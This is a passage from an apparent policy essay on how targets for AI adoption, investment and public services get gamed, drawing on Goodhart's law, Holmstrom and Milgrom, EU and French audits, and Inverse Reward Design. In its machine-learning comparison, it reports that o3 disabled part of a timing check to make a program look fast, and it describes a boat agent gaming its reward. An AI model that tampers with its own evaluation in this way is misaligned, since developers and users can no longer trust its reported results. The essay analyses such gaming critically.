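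The time-savings figure came from people's own estimates. Someone who drafts an email in five minutes instead of fifteen may notice the ten minutes saved, but not the time spent correcting a summary or reading longer emails from colleagues who use the same tool. People who enjoy a tool may also overestimate how much it helps. Even if the estimates are accurate, the time saved doesn't raise productivity unless staff use it for something valuable.

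The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences, which took place in the same period. Its evaluators asked users how much time they had saved, interviewed them and watched some of them work. Most users were satisfied, and they finished some writing tasks faster. But in a small set of observed tasks, Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis than people without it. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

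This check shows that the 26 minutes can't be treated as a measure of productivity without further evidence, but it doesn't refute the larger trial. The department was smaller, its staff did different work, and a tool may improve productivity only after people learn to use it well. Nothing suggests that officials falsified the result or that participants exaggerated on purpose, so this is a case of weak measurement, not proven gaming. If departments had to reach a target for reported minutes, however, managers could easily game it by choosing enthusiastic users and asking favourable questions.

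### Who games, and in which way

Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law separate these cases fairly well, though some fit more than one.

| Case | Who raised the measure | Main form | Is gaming proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary targets | Banks and customers, perhaps without intending to | Regressional or adversarial | No |
| Research tax cuts | Firms that the state rewards | Adversarial | Yes, though its size is an estimate |
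| English waiting times | Managers and staff of public bodies | Adversarial, and causal for the eye patients | Yes, for some trusts |
| Doing Business | Staff of the organisation that kept the score | Adversarial | Yes, with a dispute about responsibility |
| Chip export limits | A firm that the state regulates | Adversarial, with an extremal element | Yes, but legally |
| Computing centres | Local governments and developers | Causal | No, though it is likely in some places |
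| Civil service time savings | Participants in a trial | Regressional or causal | No |

Computing performance and usefulness normally rise together, so the performance score worked well for chips that engineers designed without regard to it. The chip limits have an extremal element because this link weakened for a chip that combined slow computing with fast memory, an unusual design that no ordinary customer would have asked for.

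The people who game a target usually know more than those who set it. A firm knows which of its expenses were research, and an ambulance crew knows when it arrived, but the state sees mainly what they report. Looking only for the beneficiary can miss whoever had access to the measure. In the export case, a rival country gained from the redesigned chips, but an American firm designed them. China also gained from the changes to its World Bank ranking, although the investigators' main findings concern the bank's own leaders.

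The state can also contribute to gaming by choosing not to check for it. Soviet supervisors often tolerated or encouraged gaming by factories because the same figures made the supervisors look successful. Bevan and Hood suspect something similar in England, where ministers could announce shorter waits and had little reason to order an audit that might undermine the claim. They don't prove that anyone avoided an audit for that reason, but Goodhart described the same incentive among monetary authorities.

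Bevan and Hood found that motives vary a good deal, so gaming can't simply be attributed to dishonest people. Some managers reported their own failures. One London hospital twice reported bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. Others tried to do well without hiding anything. Some broadly shared the government's goals but would manipulate a target given a reason and an opportunity, and others rejected the goals and manipulated data to hide what they were doing. Bevan and Hood could not estimate the size of each group.

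People can also move from one group to another under pressure. Suppose ten ambulance services each reach 70% of emergencies in time, against a target of 75%, and three of them alter enough records to report 75%. Those three keep their ratings, while the seven honest services look worse and their managers may lose their jobs. If the government appoints replacements from the services with good reported results, or if the remaining managers learn from what happened, more services will game the target the following year, even though nobody has become less committed to patients.

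## Where the comparison with machine learning holds, and which remedies carry over

AI systems and public bodies have both raised a measure without achieving its aim. Whether results about machines also apply to governments depends on how alike the two are in five respects:

| | A model in training | A state with an AI target |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | One training program | Ministries, agencies and firms with their own aims |
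| Optimization pressure | Strong, because every update favours more reward | Often weak in ministries, stronger in firms |
| Feedback | After every batch of attempts | Every quarter or year, often late |
| Who can rewrite the measure | The developers, unless the system finds a way to tamper with it | The government itself |
| Who can object | The developers and their testers | Courts, voters, parliaments, auditors and the press |

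### Neglected aims and weak pressure

The best argument for the comparison is that in both machine learning and government, an aim left out of the measure loses resources. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a US example from an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the responsible use of military AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

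The seven empty posts could mean that faster adoption took priority over oversight, but they could also result from a hiring freeze or a shortage of qualified applicants. The English hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments is stronger evidence of this kind of trade-off, because it used the time to meet its target for new patients.

The best argument against the comparison is that governments learn more slowly than machine learning systems. In the simplified boat race, the agent went from circling in 1% of its runs to 99% in 46 updates. A government that learned as much from each year's results as the agent did from each update would need 46 years, and its ministers and priorities would change many times in that period.

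Weak pressure can even be an advantage. When the imaginary hospital moved nurses to the entrance, the first few moves helped patients and only the later ones harmed them. A state that moves slowly, pursues several measures at once and has to respect legal minimums may stop while its proxy is still useful. This could be why England's targets shortened waits for planned operations with no detectable loss of quality.

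However, people can find a loophole without thousands of attempts. Nvidia's engineers read the export rules and designed a chip that scored just below the limit. They were more like o3, which could read the program that scored it, than the boat, which found its lagoon by accident. We can therefore probably learn more from machine-learning results about the firms and agencies that a government measures than about the government as a whole.

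Courts, voters and journalists can also object to a policy without the state's permission, whereas a training run has only the checks its developers build in. But objectors need information, and they often get it late. The harm to the English eye patients, for example, built up over two years.

### A government that changes its own yardstick

Reward tampering is a form of specification gaming in which an AI system interferes with the process that calculates its reward. When asked to write a fast program, for example, o3 disabled part of the timing. Governments can do something similar more easily, by changing the definition or repealing the law. The EU's adoption target became easier to reach when data analytics replaced big data, and New Zealand's parliament abolished the requirement to report on wellbeing.

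Yet somebody has to be able to correct a bad measure. In machine learning the developer does this, and tampering is easy to define because the system has no authority to change the measure. A government both sets the measure and pursues it, on behalf of citizens who mostly see only the result. A minister who repairs a flawed target may therefore make the same change as one who wants to hide a failure.

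The circumstances can help tell them apart. A change is more suspicious if it follows bad results, if the government stops publishing the old figures, or if nobody outside the responsible ministry had to approve it. New Zealand's repeal went through parliament in public, so "tampering" is too strong a word, but it still left citizens with less information.

### Why weaker incentives can work better

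Economists have studied a related problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. They argued that most jobs include several tasks, and that rewarding one also affects the others. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

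Suppose a ministry runs an agency that persuades small firms to start using AI and advises them on whether a tool suits them. The ministry can count the firms that sign up but can't measure the quality of the advice. Each employee spends *a* hours a week on sign-ups and *b* hours on advice, and the value of the work is √(*a* × *b*), so it is zero if either task gets no time. Employees enjoy their work up to 40 hours a week, and how tired they get depends only on their total hours.

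With a fixed wage, staff work 40 hours and don't mind how they divide them. The ministry asks for 20 hours on each task, and the value is √(20 × 20) = 20.

Now the ministry adds a bonus for sign-ups but not for advice, so staff who respond only to pay and tiredness move all their time to sign-ups. Suppose the bonus also leads them to work 50 hours. Time on sign-ups rises from 20 hours to 50, but the value falls to √(50 × 0) = 0.

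Even a tiny bonus would have this effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case, where an essential task can't be measured, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

That result is extreme because hours on the two tasks are perfectly interchangeable. For less extreme cases, they derive a formula for the best bonus on the measured task:

bonus = (*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × *k*)

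*B*₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* is the number of hours staff drop from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. In the denominator, *r* is how much staff dislike risk, *σ*² is how noisy the measure is, and *k* is how quickly extra measured work becomes tiring. The bonus should therefore be smaller when the measure is noisier, even if there is only one task.

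If the measure is exact, only the top of the formula matters. With *B*₁ = 10 and *B*₂ = 8, the best bonus depends on *d* as follows:

| Effect of an extra measured hour on the unmeasured task | *d* | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half an hour, because the tasks help each other | −0.5 | 14 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Removes half an hour | 0.5 | 6 |
| Removes an hour | 1 | 2 |
| Removes an hour and a half | 1.5 | −2 |

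In the last row the ministry should discourage sign-ups, although each one is valuable in itself.

Some patterns in private business fit the theory. Managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus, while franchisees, who also own the long-term value of their restaurant, keep at least 90% of sales. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff where individual sales are hard to measure. These patterns could have other causes, and neither is about governments. In England, the targets for planned operations seem to have had a low *d*, while the target for new eye patients at one hospital had a very high *d*. A ministry would need to know *d* before choosing how strong to make a target, but it usually doesn't know it.

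The remedy also assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus. Many nurses and civil servants will, but a company that applies for a research subsidy may not, so a weaker subsidy could produce less research. The boat learns only from its rewards, and halving them all would just delay its circling from 46 updates to 92. Chatbot developers can get closer to the effect of a fixed wage by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

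Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one group of workers, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to a second group without such incentives. For AI policy, this could mean a target for the agency that promotes adoption and a fixed budget for a separate safety institute. Separation protects the safety staff's time, but not their budget or their posts. The Pentagon's oversight office, for example, had seven vacancies even though it was separate.

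### Paired and unrewarded measures

Another remedy is to pair each measure with a second one that would get worse if people gamed the first. The agency could report both the number of firms that sign up and the share still using the tool a year later. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, manufacturers that pay by the piece often check quality carefully too.

The two measures need similar influence because, if hours are interchangeable between tasks, staff will divide their time only when an hour on either task earns them the same. The English star ratings did not meet this condition, because a few key targets counted most and follow-up eye appointments had no target.

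Pelissari and colleagues developed a way to find aims that have no measure and tried it on Brazil's strategy. They listed the strategy's nine themes, selected 30 indicators that Brazil could feasibly collect, and marked which themes each indicator belonged to. A theme with few marks may be hard to monitor. An indicator that many other countries use but that fits none of the themes may point to a subject that the strategy missed. The method can't show whether an indicator is a good one, since the marks are only yes or no. Each new indicator also takes time to collect and adds another number that someone could game.

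A government can keep some measures out of bonuses, rankings and targets, so that nobody gains much by manipulating them. Machine-learning developers do something similar when they test a model on data it wasn't trained on. Campbell's comparison of Chicago's census with its vote counts supports this, because people trusted the census, which had mattered less to politicians.

The drawback is that a measure has less effect when no reward depends on it. Waits of more than a year almost disappeared in England under the star ratings, but not in Scotland, which didn't use them. Publishing a measure can also create a reward that nobody intended, as happened when governments pursued a better *Doing Business* ranking. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of AI services and publishing only a national result.

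### What auditors found in AI plans

Independent auditors can compare a measure with what happened. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors reported on the EU's AI plans, which called for €20 billion of public and private investment between 2018 and 2020, and then €20 billion a year for a decade. The auditors found these targets vague and outdated, and unclear about how much each member state should contribute. They also found that the European Commission had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed.

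Even the amount spent was open to dispute. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the EU underspent on AI by €600 million because its research programme started late. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) put EU funding for 2021 and 2022 at more than €3 billion, above its plan of €1 billion a year. The Commission's figure covers money in calls for proposals, so the auditors and the Commission may have counted spending at different stages.

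The Commission accepted four of the eight parts of the auditors' recommendations and rejected the rest. It refused to agree investment targets with each member state because governments might crowd into popular areas such as generative AI and neglect important but less popular ones. This reasoning is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, but it applies equally to the EU-wide targets the Commission preferred. The refusal also left governments without a figure that voters could hold them to.

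The Commission also refused to set performance indicators specific to AI, arguing that the technology changes too fast and that reporting would burden funding recipients. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), the member states shared the concern about national targets and the reporting burden. But they agreed that measurable targets and indicators were necessary, and asked the Commission to assess whether it needed some for AI.

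Two years later, the journal of the European Court of Auditors (2026) published a follow-up by Mihails Kozlovs, who had led the audit. In 2025 the Commission had launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion by 2030. Only €20 billion of that is to come directly from EU funds, and it is unclear when or whether member states will provide their part. Nobody can track national and private AI funding reliably, partly because several ministries share the national funding. Of the 20 member states that answered the auditors' survey, nine had a specific budget for their AI strategy. The EU has therefore set a much larger target without fixing the main weakness of the old one.

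National auditors have also begun to examine AI strategies. In 2025, France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, whose subtitle calls for consolidating the policy's successes and widening its scope. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI, Antoine Valentin then contrasted the auditors' findings with the government's portrayal of France as a leading AI power. As a member of the National Assembly, he could use the audit to demand an answer, which the auditors couldn't do.

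Audits are slow, and they tend to take the government's ambition as given. The EU audit covered AI research funding only up to 2022, before the boom in generative AI. The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for investing too little to become a global leader, but it didn't ask whether leadership was the best use of the money. An auditor can therefore fault a government for missing an objective that was itself a mistake.

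### Targets with an expiry date

The European Commission admitted that its 2018 investment target "can no longer serve as a benchmark", because generative AI had pushed investment beyond the most ambitious forecasts. The target had by then stood unchanged for about six years, and an expiry date would have forced a decision earlier. Regular revision also removes one of the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, that nobody corrects the proxy while the machine optimizes it.

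A review date is weaker than an expiry date. The review of the EU's digital targets has slipped to 2027, and the old targets stay in force in the meantime. If a target lapsed automatically unless parliament renewed it, a government could not keep it just by delaying a review.

The EU's target for microchips shows why this remedy is risky. The EU wants to make 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. In July 2024 the Commission forecast that the EU's share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, less than a fifth of the increase needed. In an audit published in April 2025, the European Court of Auditors considered the EU very unlikely to meet the target and recommended reassessing the strategy. That September, member states argued that 20% was unrealistic and also a poor guide to Europe's priorities. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a second Chips Act, with more emphasis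 on resilience and secure supplies.

Revising the target may be sensible. During the audit, many people in the industry pointed out that Europe's strengths lie in chips for cars and factories rather than in the most advanced ones. But governments that were going to miss a target also had an incentive to criticize it. They could guard against this by continuing to publish the old figure next to any new one until the original deadline. Companies that plan factories years ahead also need some stability, and officials who dislike a target may wait for it to expire.

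### Reading a target after conditions change

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to use an outdated objective without following it literally or discarding it. It treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer doesn't think of lava and tests it only on maps with dirt and grass. If the robot follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight through lava, because the reward has no penalty for doing so.

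Their method instead considers many possible true objectives. It assumes that

probability of the written reward, given a true objective ∝ *e*^(*β* × *V*)

where *V* is how good the resulting behaviour is by the true objective, on the maps that the designer considered. The number *β* expresses how competent the designer is. On maps without lava, an objective that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. The written reward therefore can't distinguish between them, and the robot keeps both as possibilities.

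The robot then chooses the route with the best worst-case result across the plausible objectives. Suppose the route through lava takes 4 steps, the route around it takes 7, and crossing lava may carry either no penalty or a penalty equal to 10 steps. In the worst case the lava route counts as 14 steps, so the robot goes around.

In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had no category for lava. All the robots did worse when software first sorted every patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target. The others did worse because the sorting made it harder to infer the possible objectives.

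An official could read the EU's €20 billion a year in the same way, by asking which aims would have made it a reasonable choice in 2018. Here are three possibilities:

| Possible aim | What it implied in 2018 | What it implies after the investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the United States and China | Invest more | €20 billion a year is far too little |
| Fund Europe's promising projects | Invest more | The right sum depends on the projects |
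| Show investors that AI is a priority | Invest more | €20 billion no longer impresses anyone |

In 2018 nobody could tell from the target which of these aims it was meant to serve, because all of them favoured more investment. The aims now favour different policies, so an official who relied on the old number would be acting as if someone had chosen between them, when nobody had. The official would do better to look for measures that serve several of the aims, such as finding out where AI money goes, and to ask ministers which aim they meant.

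Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Similarly, a ministry that did only what was safe under every reading of its target would miss good opportunities.

The method can't recover an aim that nobody thought to consider. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, assumes little about the possible objectives but still needs initial probabilities for them. Both papers assume that the designer was trying to write a good reward. A minister may have chosen a figure because it sounded impressive or was easy to reach, in which case it is better evidence of the minister's wish to look successful than of the policy's purpose.

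Interpreting a target by its purpose can also make the target impossible to miss. If Canada reached only 45% adoption in 2034, a minister could argue that the real aim had always been productivity. New Zealand's governments could meet their wellbeing requirement by relabelling existing goals, while the fixed target for child hardship gave critics a result to point to. Officials could therefore cite a target's inferred purpose when asking for a new target, but they would still have to report against the old one until parliament approved the change.
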